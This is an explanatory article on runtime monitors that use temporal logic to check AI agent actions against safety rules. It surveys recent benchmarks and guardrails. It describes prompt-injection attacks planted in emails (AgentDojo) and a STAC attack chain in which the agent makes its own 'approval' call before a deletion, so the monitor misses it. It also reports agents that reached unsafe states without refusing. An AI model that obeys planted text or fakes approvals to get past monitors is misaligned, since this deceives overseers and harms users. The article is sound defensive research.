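# Runtime monitors for AI agent actions that are safe at one time and dangerous at another

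## Why the same action can be safe now and dangerous a moment later

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science in which a program called a monitor follows another system as it runs and reports whether that system keeps to a stated rule. The field took its name from a workshop first held in 2001, and NASA engineers were among its early users. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses actions and their order. The actions can be calls to software tools or movements of a robot. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly this definition in its survey of 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents.

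The safety of many agent actions depends on the circumstances. For example, deleting a folder is safe once its backup has finished, but deleting it earlier can lose data. A filter that examines only the action has to allow the deletion in both cases or forbid it in both. To tell the cases apart, a check needs facts about the current state of the environment, and sometimes about how it reached that state. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what was true before, is true now or must be true later, lets an engineer write such checks precisely enough for a machine to run.

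### A conveyor in a gated cell

In a hypothetical factory, a maintenance agent looks after a packaging line. One of its actions, `start`, sets a conveyor moving inside a fenced cell, which people sometimes enter through a gate to clear jams. The command is always the same, but it is dangerous when someone is in the cell.

Accidents of this kind also happen without AI. In June 2016, a 20-year-old machine operator at an auto-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama, entered a cell of robots to troubleshoot a sensor fault. One of the machines started up, a robotic arm struck her, and she died of her injuries. Her employer pleaded guilty to a charge related to the death, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

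The *world state* is everything true of the agent's surroundings at a given moment, whether or not anyone observes it. It includes a fitter crouching behind the conveyor motor, even if no sensor has detected them. A *proposition* is a statement about one moment that is either true or false, such as `gate_closed` or `person_inside`. The *labelling function* is the component that assigns true or false to each proposition based on sensor data, tool results or text, and it can be wrong. The *trace* is the recorded sequence of actions and propositions, here with a time on each entry.

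Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. They argue that true and false are not enough verdicts while the trace is still growing. For example, if the rule is that nobody ever enters the cell, a single entry permanently breaks it, but an hour without an entry doesn't prove that the rule will hold, because somebody may walk in during the next minute. So a monitor needs a third verdict, undecided, and should report true or false only when no continuation of the trace could change the answer.

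### Order and time limits

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought to program verification in 1977, adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Of the operators below, three refer to later points in the trace and two refer to earlier ones.

| Operator | Meaning | Example from the cell |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later moment | G(not `person_inside`): nobody is ever inside |
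| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later moment | F `stopped`: the belt stops sooner or later |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that | `gate_closed` U `stopped`: the gate stays closed until the belt stops |
| p S q (since) | q held at some moment up to now, and p has held ever since | `gate_closed` S `cell_cleared`: the gate has stayed closed since somebody cleared the cell |
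| O p (once) | p held at least once, now or earlier | O `scan_clear`: some scan has found the cell empty |

LTL can express the order of events but not their duration. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) gives the example of a traffic light that must stay green for 30 seconds. To check this with order alone, a monitor must sample the light at a known rate and count the samples. Metric temporal logic (MTL) instead attaches a time interval to the operator. F[0,1s] `stopped` means that the belt stops within one second from now, and O[0,5s] `scan_clear` means that some scan in the last five seconds found the cell empty. Signal temporal logic (STL) also handles real-valued measurements such as distance and speed.

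The monitoring tool *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) offers two models of time, and in one of them an interval of 5 means five entries in the trace, not five seconds. Under that model, a five-second rule written for a sensor that reports once a second becomes a half-second rule when someone replaces the sensor with one that reports ten times a second.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares two monitors on eighteen traces of simulated medical evacuations. The first checked the full rules, including their time limits, and reported violations at six points. The second cannot express time windows, so it checked the same rules without them and reported five of the six. The order of events was enough to detect those five, and only the remaining violation depended on a time limit. Six violations are far too few to estimate how often time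 limits make the difference.

### Four rules for the conveyor

```
R1: G(start → not person_inside)
R2: G(start → (gate_closed S cell_cleared))
R3: G(start → O[0,5s] scan_clear)
R4: G((running and gate_open) → F[0,1s] stopped)
```

The arrow means "if … then". An if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the first three rules are satisfied as long as the agent leaves the conveyor alone. The rules look alike, but each depends on a different kind of fact: the current state of the cell, its history, the age of a piece of information, and a reaction after the belt has started moving.

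R1 requires that nobody is inside when the agent starts the belt. This rule doesn't need temporal logic, because the G only means "check this every time", and an if-statement before the start command does the same. When a sensor can reliably report the deciding fact at the moment of action, an engineer should use just the if-statement. Temporal logic is useful when the decision depends on a past event or a deadline.

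R2 depends on past events. The proposition `cell_cleared` becomes true when a worker standing outside the fence presses a button to confirm that the cell is empty, and R2 permits a start only if the gate has stayed closed ever since. The button has to be outside because a worker could otherwise shut the gate from inside the cell, press the button and satisfy R2 while standing next to the belt. US workplace rules impose a similar duty on people. Before a worker restores energy to a machine after servicing, somebody must check that all employees have left the area or are safely positioned, according to *Release from Lockout/Tagout*, guidance from OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator.

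Two hypothetical runs show what R2 adds. In run B, a second worker enters at 40 seconds, closes the gate and kneels behind the motor, where the scanner does not reach.

| Time | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Gate closed, worker confirms cell empty | Gate closed, worker confirms cell empty |
| 40 s | Gate closed | Gate opens |
| 45 s | Gate closed | Gate closes |
| 58 s | Scan finds nobody | Scan finds nobody |
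| 60 s | Agent starts the belt | Agent starts the belt |
| R1 at 60 s | Passes | Passes |
| R2 at 60 s | Passes | Violated |
| R3 at 60 s | Passes | Passes |

At 60 seconds, the same propositions hold in both traces, so any rule that checks only the present gives the same result for both runs. R1 and R3 both pass run B because `person_inside` comes from the scanner, which missed the worker. R2 distinguishes the runs by detecting that nobody has confirmed that the cell is clear since the gate last opened. It does not detect the worker either, so if the worker had walked out again at 44 seconds, R2 would still have reported a violation on a harmless start. This would be a false alarm, which is a warning or block on a run that would have stayed safe.

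A program can also enforce R2 without a formula by setting a flag when somebody presses the button, clearing it when the gate opens, and checking it before every start. A monitor generated from R2 does much the same thing internally. The advantages of the formula are that it is one line long, a second person can check it against the safety manual, and software can derive the bookkeeping from it. The gain is slight with one flag but probably large with forty that interact. The pattern is also an ordinary one. For example, Ulus uses "since" for a household robot that warns people about an open front door and may warn again only after the door has closed.

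R3 accepts only a clear scan from the last five seconds, because one from this morning is poor evidence about the cell now. Because R3 sets only a maximum age, a monitor needs to store only the time since the most recent clear scan. *TEMPORA* (2025), a paper on verifying timed rules about the past, explains this method for the more general "since" operator.

R3 is looser than it looks, however. Suppose a scan four seconds ago found the cell empty and another scan one second ago found a person. R3 still passes, because "once in the last five seconds" remains true whatever came afterwards. R1 would catch this run if `person_inside` came from the same scanner, but R3 alone does not. A tighter version uses "since", with `scan_blocked` standing for a scan that finds somebody:

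```
G(start → ((not scan_blocked) S[0,5s] scan_clear))
```

This asks for a clear scan within five seconds and no bad news after it.

R1 to R3 apply only when the action starts, so they don't help if somebody opens the gate ten seconds later and the action becomes dangerous while under way. R4 covers that case by requiring the belt to stop within one second. Industry already uses this idea. The OSHA Technical Manual describes robots that, in most circumstances, reach a safe state automatically when a worker enters the guarded space.

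If the gate opens at 70 seconds and the belt keeps running, the monitor cannot report a violation of R4 until 71 seconds, when the person may already have reached the belt. Monitoring R4 therefore tests whether the stopping mechanism works, but something else has to stop the belt. Reelay accepts only operators that refer to the past, so its verdicts never depend on future events. To use R4 there, an engineer would rewrite it to report a violation when the belt was running with the gate open more than a second ago and has not stopped since. This makes the rule easier to run, but it does not make the warning any earlier.

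### Transient hazards and hidden hazards

A hazard can get past these rules by being brief or by being out of sight. The two problems have little in common.

A *transient hazard* lasts briefly compared with the time needed to observe, decide and act, so the same hazard can be transient for one system and not for another. If somebody reaches through the open gate for a dropped glove and is out again in two seconds, a hard-wired switch that cuts the power in a few hundredths of a second has ample time to react. The hazard is transient for a language model that takes ten seconds to produce its next action, because the whole episode fits between one decision and the next.

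A *hidden hazard* is present, perhaps for hours, but the monitor's current observations do not reveal it. The worker behind the motor in run B is an example. Faster sensing does not help, because a camera aimed at the wrong wall misses the worker at any frame rate. Another sensor can help, as can evidence from the past, which is how R2 caught run B. R3 and R4 mainly address transient hazards. R3 limits how old the evidence may be, and R4 limits how long the belt may run after the gate opens. A hazard can be both transient and hidden.

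### How researchers define and test danger that depends on the situation

Older safety tests for robots controlled by language models mostly used instructions that were recognizably dangerous on their own. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) formally distinguishes two kinds of risk. Let I be the instruction, K the agent's general knowledge and O its observation of the scene. Let h = 1 when the listed information is enough to conclude that carrying out the instruction is unsafe, and h = 0 otherwise. A risk is *instruction-explicit* if h(I, K) = 1. It is *environment-grounded* if h(I, K) = 0 and h(I, K, O) = 1, meaning that the instruction sounds harmless and the danger is apparent only from the scene. Examples of environment-grounded risks include turning on an induction cooker with an empty pot on it, and flipping a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk.

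Starting the conveyor with a visible person in the cell fits this definition. The case of the worker behind the motor does not, because the definition requires the observation to be sufficient, and h(I, K, O) stays at 0 when the danger is not visible in O. Environment-grounded risk therefore excludes hidden hazards, unless O also includes the agent's earlier observations.

The agents did badly even when the danger was in plain view. Sun and Zhang ran three models from the GPT-6 family as coding agents controlling a robot arm on 36 simulated tasks, some of which involved malicious users or planted instructions. When a well-meaning user made an ordinary request, between 71% and 100% of runs reached an unsafe state, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. These percentages are consistent with a group of 17 tasks, so one task is worth about six percentage points. No model refused or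 asked for confirmation on any of the 36 tasks. In a single trial on a physical arm, the agent wiped a bare memory module with a visibly wet tissue while the module was in clear view of the wrist camera.

Perception explains only part of the problem. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev et al., 2026) gave models a complete written description of a household scene, so they didn't have to perceive it. It created matched cases by changing the scene while keeping the action the same. For example, wiping a stove burner with a cloth is safe when the burner is cold and unsafe when it is hot. The best models judged more than 90% of cases correctly when asked about one action at a time. When asked to write a full plan for a chore in a room with an average of twelve potential hazards, Gemini-3-pro produced a successful, safe plan 78% of the time, and the other eight models did so less than 65% of the time.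 All nine models are now at least a generation old.

Some of that drop comes from small risks adding up. If a single mistake makes the whole plan unsafe, a planner that avoids each of twelve independent hazards with 98% probability finishes safely only about 78% of the time. This is a reason to check every action as it comes up, but a monitor that errs on 2% of its checks will also make at least one error on many long tasks.

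Software agents have the same problem. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) took desktop tasks that its agent could already complete and changed only the surrounding files, settings or permissions, keeping the instructions identical and always leaving a safe way to finish. The agent completed 37.8% of the 45 modified tasks unsafely. When the strongest guardrail model checked each action first, this fell to 33.3%, a difference of two tasks. In a separate test of single decisions, the guardrail received the instruction, the state of the screen just before the action, and the proposed action. That is enough for a rule like R1, but it leaves out the history that R2 relies on. The experiment did not test whether including history would have prevented more unsafe completions. *PASTABench* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It evaluates monitors on runs where danger builds up through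 successive changes in the environment, and it measures, among other things, whether the monitor intervenes within a suitable window.

A second way to divide these dangers is by what triggers them. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a risk *situational* when a state of the world becomes hazardous in combination with what the agent is about to do. For example, a dusty plate is harmless until the agent intends to put food on it. A *temporal* risk is an unsafe state, such as a running tap, that persists whatever the agent does next and that the agent must resolve before the task ends. R1 describes a situational risk. A temporal risk needs a rule like R4, but with the end of the task as the deadline instead of one second.

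Sima and colleagues class R2 and R3 as situational because an intended start triggers them, yet both rules depend on the past, so "temporal" in this scheme does not mean "needs temporal logic". The scheme accounts for the past through the agent's belief, an estimate of the world state built from everything the agent has observed and done so far. The agent keeps this belief because it never has access to the full state, and the rules are checked against it. If the agent saw the tap running and then turned away, the belief still contains a running tap, and a rule written in the present tense can act on it.

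So the memory can be in the formula, as in R2, or in the belief that the formula reads. The second arrangement is more flexible, but a vision-language model updates the belief, and one missed update gives the wrong input to every rule that uses it. R2 fails only if the record of the gate or the button is wrong. Both arrangements depend on what was recorded. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded agent runs through a temporal-logic monitor and found that it added value where the trace held trustworthy history. Where approvals and timestamps were missing, its history-dependent rules could only detect risky types of action.

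## Turning the state of the world into facts a monitor can check

The conveyor rules refer to `gate_closed` and `cell_cleared`, but a factory supplies only voltages, scanner readings and log entries. The labelling function turns these into propositions, and the monitor works from its output alone. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, define it as

```
L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P
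```

I is the set of possible inputs to the agent, and O is the set of its possible outputs. The plus sign means a non-empty sequence of input-output pairs. P is the set of propositions that the rules can use, and 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. L takes all the agent's inputs and outputs so far and returns the set of propositions that are true now. Any proposition not in that set counts as false.

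In the simplest case, the labelling function L uses only the latest input and output. Alamdari and colleagues note that a single language model output often reveals only part of what matters, so L may also need earlier outputs. In the conveyor cell, the sensors should also report directly to L, because it would otherwise miss whatever the agent leaves out of its messages.

### From a raw record to a proposition

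Software agents leave fairly structured records. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking agents that use tools, each entry in the trace contains the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the entry's position in the sequence. A labelling function for the conveyor could combine these entries with sensor readings as follows.

| Raw record | Test | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Agent calls `set_motor` with speed 0.4 | Speed is above 0 and the belt was standing still | `start` is true |
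| Gate switch reads 24 volts | Voltage is above 20 | `gate_closed` is true |
| Scanner reports a person with confidence 0.62 | Confidence is above 0.5 | `person_inside` is true, `scan_clear` is false |
| Somebody presses the outside button | Gate switch reads "closed" at that moment | `cell_cleared` is true |

The test for `start` needs a record of whether the belt is already running, because the same motor command only changes the speed if it is. The scanner test depends on a threshold that somebody had to choose. With a threshold of 0.7, the same scan would count as clear and R1 would permit the start.

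The choice of propositions also affects what happens when data is missing. If the scanner is unplugged, `person_inside` never becomes true, so R1 passes every start. R3 requires a recent `scan_clear`, which never becomes true either, so R3 reports a violation on every start. The second failure is annoying but safe. An engineer should therefore write rules that require evidence of safety, not just a lack of evidence of danger.

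### How one wrong label changes a verdict

Records also pick up errors on their way to the monitor. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, model four faults: an entry changes, disappears, swaps places with its neighbour or appears twice. They mention messages from a Mars mission that arrive out of order, and drones whose lost telemetry causes false readings, so that engineers have to tune the monitors by hand. The four faults have different effects on R2, which requires the gate to have stayed closed since somebody confirmed that the cell was empty.

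| Fault | Example | R2 when the belt starts |
|---|---|---|
| Lost entry | In run B, the record of the open gate never arrives | Passes, although somebody has entered |
| Swapped entries | A worker confirms that the cell is empty, the gate opens at once, and the two records arrive in reverse order | Passes, although somebody may have entered |
| Changed entry | In run A, a loose contact makes the switch read "open" once | Violated, although nobody has entered |
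| Repeated entry | Any record arrives twice | Correct |

Repeated entries do not affect R2, because "since" depends on the order of entries and not on their number. They would affect a rule whose time window counts entries.

An error in R2's input also has a longer effect than one in R1's. If the scanner briefly reports a person who isn't there, R1 blocks starts only during that moment, but if the gate switch briefly reads "open" by mistake, R2 treats every later start as a violation until somebody presses the button again. Missing a real opening is worse, because R2 then permits every start until the gate next opens.

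A labelling function can mark a missing reading as unknown instead of guessing its value. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, do this and work out which verdicts remain possible. Suppose the gate switch reports once a second and the reading at 50 seconds is missing. The gate may have been open then, so the monitor cannot determine whether R2 holds at 60 seconds. Their method can also use assumptions about the system. If opening and closing this gate takes at least three seconds, the "closed" readings at 49 and 51 seconds rule out an entry, so R2 holds.

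Filling gaps this way works for readings that normally arrive. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) point out that a monitor typically observes only some of a system's propositions, and no method of filling gaps helps with a fact that no sensor ever detects.

### Labels from code and labels from models

Fixed code turns a switch reading or a database result into a label, so the same record always produces the same label, and an engineer who finds a wrong label can trace it to a line of code. Other propositions require a judgement about text or an image, such as whether a message warned the customer or whether the object beside the stove can burn. In practice, a language or vision model has to make that judgement. The model can label things that nobody listed in advance, but its errors are harder to predict, and it may label two nearly identical scenes differently.

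Alamdari and colleagues tested language models as labellers on the action logs of agents in three text-based environments: delivering packages, cooking and doing school science experiments. They took the correct labels from code that read the simulator's state. The test measured how well each method found violations of rules about the order of events. Small models that only labelled each step, with a temporal-logic monitor checking the labels against the rules, did better than the largest models that read the whole log and judged it without a monitor. Giving the large models the correct labels did not reliably help them, so their main difficulty was probably keeping track of events over time.

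This supports having a model supply the labels and a monitor apply the rules. It doesn't show that the labels are reliable, and the proof that the monitor's verdicts are correct assumes a perfect labeller. Labelling was also fairly easy in this test, because a line in an action log usually includes the names of the action and the object, whereas a camera image doesn't.

### What recorded agent runs leave out

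Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from three published collections through an existing monitor called MonPoly. AgentDojo tests whether text planted in emails and other content can make an agent do something its user did not ask for. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of calls that look harmless individually but lead to a harmful last step. R-Judge contains 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The main AgentDojo results come from runs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is several generations old.

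The labelling function searched the names of tools for keywords. A name containing `delete` counted as a destructive action, `send_money` as a financial one and `confirm` as an approval. Five general rules then required an earlier approval for any action that destroys something, switches off a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a device. In simplified form, the rule for destructive actions is:

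```
G(destructive → O approved)
```

In one STAC attack, the agent searched a database, read a record, called `confirm_for_deletion` and then called `delete`. The labelling function discarded the first two calls and labelled the other two as an approval followed by a destructive action. This satisfied the rule, so the monitor missed the attack. The agent had made the "approval" call itself, so the call didn't show that any person had agreed.

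| Recorded runs | Number | Share on which a rule fired |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 71.8% |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 301 | 23.6% |
| Benign AgentDojo runs | 123 | 29.3% |
| Safe R-Judge records | 270 | 16.3% |

The figure for unsafe R-Judge records is low because most of them involve harmful text, such as bad advice or a privacy leak, with nothing unusual in the sequence of tool calls.

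Temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these results. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so `O approved` is always false, and the rule above reduces to `G(not destructive)`. The monitor therefore fired whenever the agent took a risky type of action, and a list of forbidden keywords would have done the same. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where users also have good reasons to move money, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs. The choice of monitor made no difference, since three others, one with a machine-checked algorithm, fired on exactly the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly.

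An audit of the three collections shows what the rules had to work with.

| Information in the trace | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| User confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Identity of recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Identity of the object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Timestamps | None | None | None |
| Structured state before and after an action | None | None | None |

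Each AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, at the start, so the user cannot answer a proposal and there are no approvals for better text extraction to recover. STAC averages 2.61 user messages per run. Kekatos and colleagues searched those messages for permission and found it in 39 of the 483 chains, but the user gave it before the harmful step in only three of them.

The gap is specific to collections of attacks. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the agent must ask before it changes anything, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain a user's permission before such a change. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot show how many attacks the rules would catch. Because they lacked timestamped data, Kekatos and colleagues could test their three rules with time limits only on logs they wrote themselves.

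Errors in the keyword search also lowered detection. The search chose exactly the right category for 47 of the 54 tool names that the researchers had labelled by hand. An early version treated `ack`, short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. Those letters also occur in "Slack", so `invite_user_to_slack` counted as an approval and disabled every later rule in the same run, which is the long-lasting kind of error described above for R2. Correcting the list of approval words raised detection in AgentDojo's Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

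### Who is being paid

The monitor did better with a rule that used information the traces do contain. In two of AgentDojo's banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier who appears among the past transactions. In the attack, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. A check on the type of action gives the same answer for both, but the following rule distinguishes them:

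```
G(transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))
```

The variable p stands for an account, and the rule must hold for every p. The labelling function makes `known_payee(p)` true when p appears in a sender or recipient field of earlier account data. MonPoly's language, metric first-order temporal logic, is MTL with variables like p.

In GPT-4o's banking tests, the payee rule fired on 24.0% of benign runs, compared with 44.0% for the general rule about moving money, but detection of successful attacks also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 benign runs, so the improvement amounts to five fewer false alarms. GPT-4o also appears to be a favourable case, since the median reduction in benign firing across the 22 models in AgentDojo's collection was eight percentage points. The reduction is still worth having. It came from a better label, because the formula has the same shape as the general rule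 but uses `known_payee`, which is sometimes true, instead of `approved`, which never was.

A monitor also needs an authenticated history, because an attacker who can write to that history can make a rule pass when it should fail.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event:

- `timestamp`, `session_id`
- `actor`, `tool`, `action`, `object`, `recipient`
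- `source`, `trust_domain`
- `approval_id`
- `state_before`, `state_after`

The conveyor needs several of these fields. R3 and R4 need `timestamp`, R1 needs `state_before`, and R2 needs something like `approval_id` for the button press, plus a record of the gate between the press and the start. The software that runs the agent can record these fields with little overhead when it calls a tool. But an approval field stays empty if the user never gets a chance to approve anything, so benchmark designers would also have to change how users and agents interact.

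### Judging one action in two different rooms

For a bank transfer, `state_before` can be a row in a database, but for a household robot it has to include many facts, such as whether the stove is hot. The CAPSafe benchmark by Farag and colleagues provides this information as text and tests only the judgement based on it.

The benchmark describes each hazard by an action, the kinds of object involved and the properties that make the action dangerous. For wiping a hot burner, the action is `Wipe`, the objects are a burner and a cloth, and the properties are the burner's temperature and whether it is on. To build an unsafe case, the researchers copied a description of a household scene and set those properties to dangerous values. For the matching safe case, they kept the original values or changed them to harmless ones. They repeated this for 41 hazards, which produced 732,370 action-scene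 pairs, and selected 500 safe and 500 unsafe pairs that were as varied as possible.

Nine models then had to classify each action as safe or unsafe. Overall accuracy ranged from 64.6% to 92.6%.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognized | Safe actions recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 84.0% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 89.6% |

A monitor that used Gemini-3-pro's answers as labels would miss almost no hazards in this test, but it would block nearly one safe action in four. Even Qwen3-32B, the most accurate model, would flag many safe actions in ordinary use, where most actions are safe. Suppose one action in a hundred is unsafe and the model does as well as it did here. Out of 10,000 actions, it would flag about 92 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 650 safe ones, so roughly seven out of eight warnings would be false alarms.

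The researchers' own answers came from fixed code that compares the written properties with a list of 41 hazards. Once a scene's properties are written down, an engineer should use such code for every hazard on the list and the model for the rest. The code can't catch hazards missing from the list, and a real kitchen has more than 41.

### Letting a vision model write the checks

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a safeguard in which a vision-language model lists the visible objects before each action, along with relevant attributes such as whether something is sharp or switched on. The model retrieves three similar cases from a memory of earlier situations and writes short Python tests for the proposed action. An ordinary Python interpreter runs the tests, and the safeguard blocks the action if any of them finds a hazard. For example, it can block the command to switch on a microwave when the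 model has listed a metal fork inside.

The model also reads the user's instruction at the start and writes requirements about the order of actions. A *prerequisite* requires one action to happen before another and corresponds to the operator O. An *obligation* sets a deadline for a later action, such as turning the stove off within two steps of turning it on, and corresponds to F with a limit. An *adjacency* requirement requires one action to follow another immediately. If the agent breaks a requirement, the safeguard inserts the missing action into its plan. The limits are measured in steps, not seconds, so a stove that must be turned off "within two steps" could stay on for five seconds or ten minutes.

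The tests of RoboSafe used three types of agent in a simulated home, all running on GPT-4o, with Gemini-2.5-flash as the safeguard's model. On single hazardous instructions, the agents carried out 84.1% of the dangerous plans without a safeguard and 4.8% with RoboSafe, which gave the correct reason for refusing in 89.9% of cases. The agents completed 89.0% of safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 96.2% without it. With ThinkSafe, a rival safeguard in which a model judges the danger of each action, they carried out 7.6% of the dangerous plans but completed only 24.1% of safe tasks.

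These results are weaker evidence about reading the state of a room than they seem. The examples of dangerous instructions include pouring water on a laptop that is switched on, and putting a fork into a microwave and turning it on. The danger is clear from the words alone. Farag and colleagues also classify SafeAgentBench, the benchmark behind this test, as having no situational hazards.

RoboSafe did much worse on long tasks with requirements about the order of actions. Agents using it produced a safe plan in 36.7% of cases, up from 10.0% without a safeguard, and successfully executed a safe plan in 32.0% of cases. The Python interpreter checks requirements exactly, but the check works only if the model generated the right requirement and described the scene correctly. The published results do not separate failures caused by missing requirements from those caused by incorrect scene descriptions.

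### Finding the dangerous object before judging it

In *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute many wrong labels to where a model directs its attention. In a cluttered kitchen, a vision-language model may overlook metal cutlery on a plate, or call any microwave dangerous regardless of what is inside. Their safeguard, also called HomeGuard, must locate the relevant objects before deciding whether an action is safe. It draws a box around the object the agent will handle and describes its state, then does the same for nearby objects that could make the action dangerous.

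The training data uses matched scenes, as CAPSafe does, but with images. An image-editing model used photographs of real homes to create a dangerous and a harmless version of a scene for the same instruction. In one pair, the microwave contains a metal bowl in one image and a ceramic bowl in the other. The researchers first trained the model on worked examples, then rewarded it both for correct verdicts and for drawing its boxes in the right places.

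They tested it on 512 unsafe and 272 safe images that were not in the training data.

| Model | Unsafe scenes flagged | Correct hazard named | Safe scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 67.6% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 87.5% | 61.0% | 25.2% |
| HomeGuard-8B | 91.0% | 74.9% | 13.1% |

HomeGuard flagged 91.0% of unsafe scenes but named the correct hazard in only 74.9% (the first two columns). A wrong explanation may be harmless if the safeguard simply blocks the action, but it matters for a temporal monitor. A monitor that has to store `metal_in_microwave` until somebody removes the bowl needs the correct proposition, because a general label of "unsafe" doesn't specify what has to change.

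Locating the objects clearly helped reduce false alarms. When the researchers removed the reward for accurate boxes from a smaller version of HomeGuard, it still flagged about 91% of unsafe scenes, but the share of safe scenes it flagged rose from 22.0% to 42.4%. In one safe scene, the untrained model treated a bottle as a fire risk because it assumed the bottle was close to the stove. HomeGuard checked the area around the stove and correctly found nothing dangerous there.

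HomeGuard raised more false alarms on other benchmarks than on its own. The 8B version flagged 25.0% of safe cases in MSSBench, another test of situational safety, and 30.7% in SafeAgentBench, whose images come from a simulator. Even so, when Lu and colleagues gave its warnings to a model planning household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 29.5% to 45.7%.

HomeGuard checks a single 2D image and covers only static hazards, so it could supply a label such as `burner_hot` for a rule about the present. It keeps no record that a tap was running before the camera turned away. To keep that record, the labelling function would have to store each label with a timestamp, and the monitor would need a rule for when a label is too old to use.

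## Building a monitor from a temporal formula

Once the labelling function supplies true and false propositions, software can generate the rest of the monitor from the formula. For a rule about the past, the monitor only has to store a few values and update them with each new entry. For a rule about the future, the software can either build an automaton (a machine with a fixed set of states) or rewrite the formula as the trace grows.

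### Rules about the past

R2 permits a start only when `gate_closed S cell_cleared` is true. A monitor could check this by searching back through the trace for the last confirmation, but a recursion makes the search unnecessary:

```
now(A S B) = B or (A and previous(A S B))
```

The formula A S B ("A since B") is true if B held at some entry and A has held at every entry after it. This means it is true at the current entry if B holds now, or if A holds now and the formula was true at the previous entry. The monitor therefore stores one true-or-false value for each "since", starting with false. The operator O works the same way with A always true, so its value stays true once p has occurred.

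In the following run, the presence sensor detects nobody at any point.

| Time | Event | `gate_closed` | `cell_cleared` | Stored value for R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Worker confirms that the cell is empty | True | True | True |
| 10 s | Gate opens | False | False | False |
| 14 s | Gate closes | True | False | False |
| 20 s | Agent proposes `start` | True | False | False |

R1 passes at 20 seconds because `person_inside` is false. R2 flags the start. Its stored value became false when the gate opened, and it stays false after the gate closes until the button is pressed again.

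In the recursion, B alone makes the formula true, whatever A is at that moment. If a worker pressed the button with the gate open and then closed the gate, the stored value would be true at both entries, although somebody could have walked in between the two. The labelling function should therefore accept a press only while the gate switch reads "closed".

### Adding a time limit

For a rule with only a maximum age, such as R3, the monitor stores the time of the latest event. For A S[0,5s] B, it also erases that time whenever A fails. One stored time is not enough when the window excludes the most recent moments. For O[2s,5s] p, a p from one second ago is too recent now but will count a second from now, so the monitor has to store the time of every p from the last five seconds.

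Kekatos and colleagues wrote three rules with time limits and ran them through the MonPoly monitor. Under each rule, the same action passes or fails depending only on how much time has passed.

| Rule | Timing of the action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An export needs consent from the last 24 hours | 12 hours after consent | Passes |
| | 48 hours after consent | Violation |
| | 10 hours after renewed consent | Passes |
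| A device may receive at most two commands in six hours | Third command, 5 hours after the first | Violation |
| | Third command, 10 hours after the first | Passes |
| Executing a command needs authorization from the last 8 hours | 6 hours after authorization | Passes |
| | 40 hours after authorization | Violation |
| | 4 hours after renewed authorization | Passes |

To check the consent rule, the monitor must store one time for each object that the agent might export. To check the limit on commands, it must store the times of the last two commands to each device, since a third command violates the limit only if both earlier ones fall within the past six hours.

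Kekatos and colleagues wrote these logs themselves, so the verdicts show what the language can express but don't measure how often agents act on expired consent. The consent rule also has the same weakness as R3. It uses "once", so it would allow an export an hour after the user withdrew consent given that morning. A "since" that ends when the user withdraws consent would fix this.

They also wrote a 20-event log of a smart building, in which MonPoly flagged all six violations and none of the seven compliant actions. One rule allows a temperature setting above 28 degrees only during maintenance. It also uses "since", here to check that maintenance has started and nobody has ended it.

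### Three verdicts for rules about the future

Engineers often write rules that look forward. For example, `(not start) U cell_cleared` forbids any start before the first confirmation. For a finite trace u and a formula φ, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define the three possible verdicts as follows:

```
verdict(u, φ) = satisfied   if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
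                violated    if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
                undecided   otherwise
```

Their own example, which has the same form as the conveyor formula, is that a C++ program must not launch a thread until it has finished initializing. The rule is permanently broken if the program launches a thread first and permanently satisfied if it finishes initializing first. The monitor has to keep checking until one of these happens.

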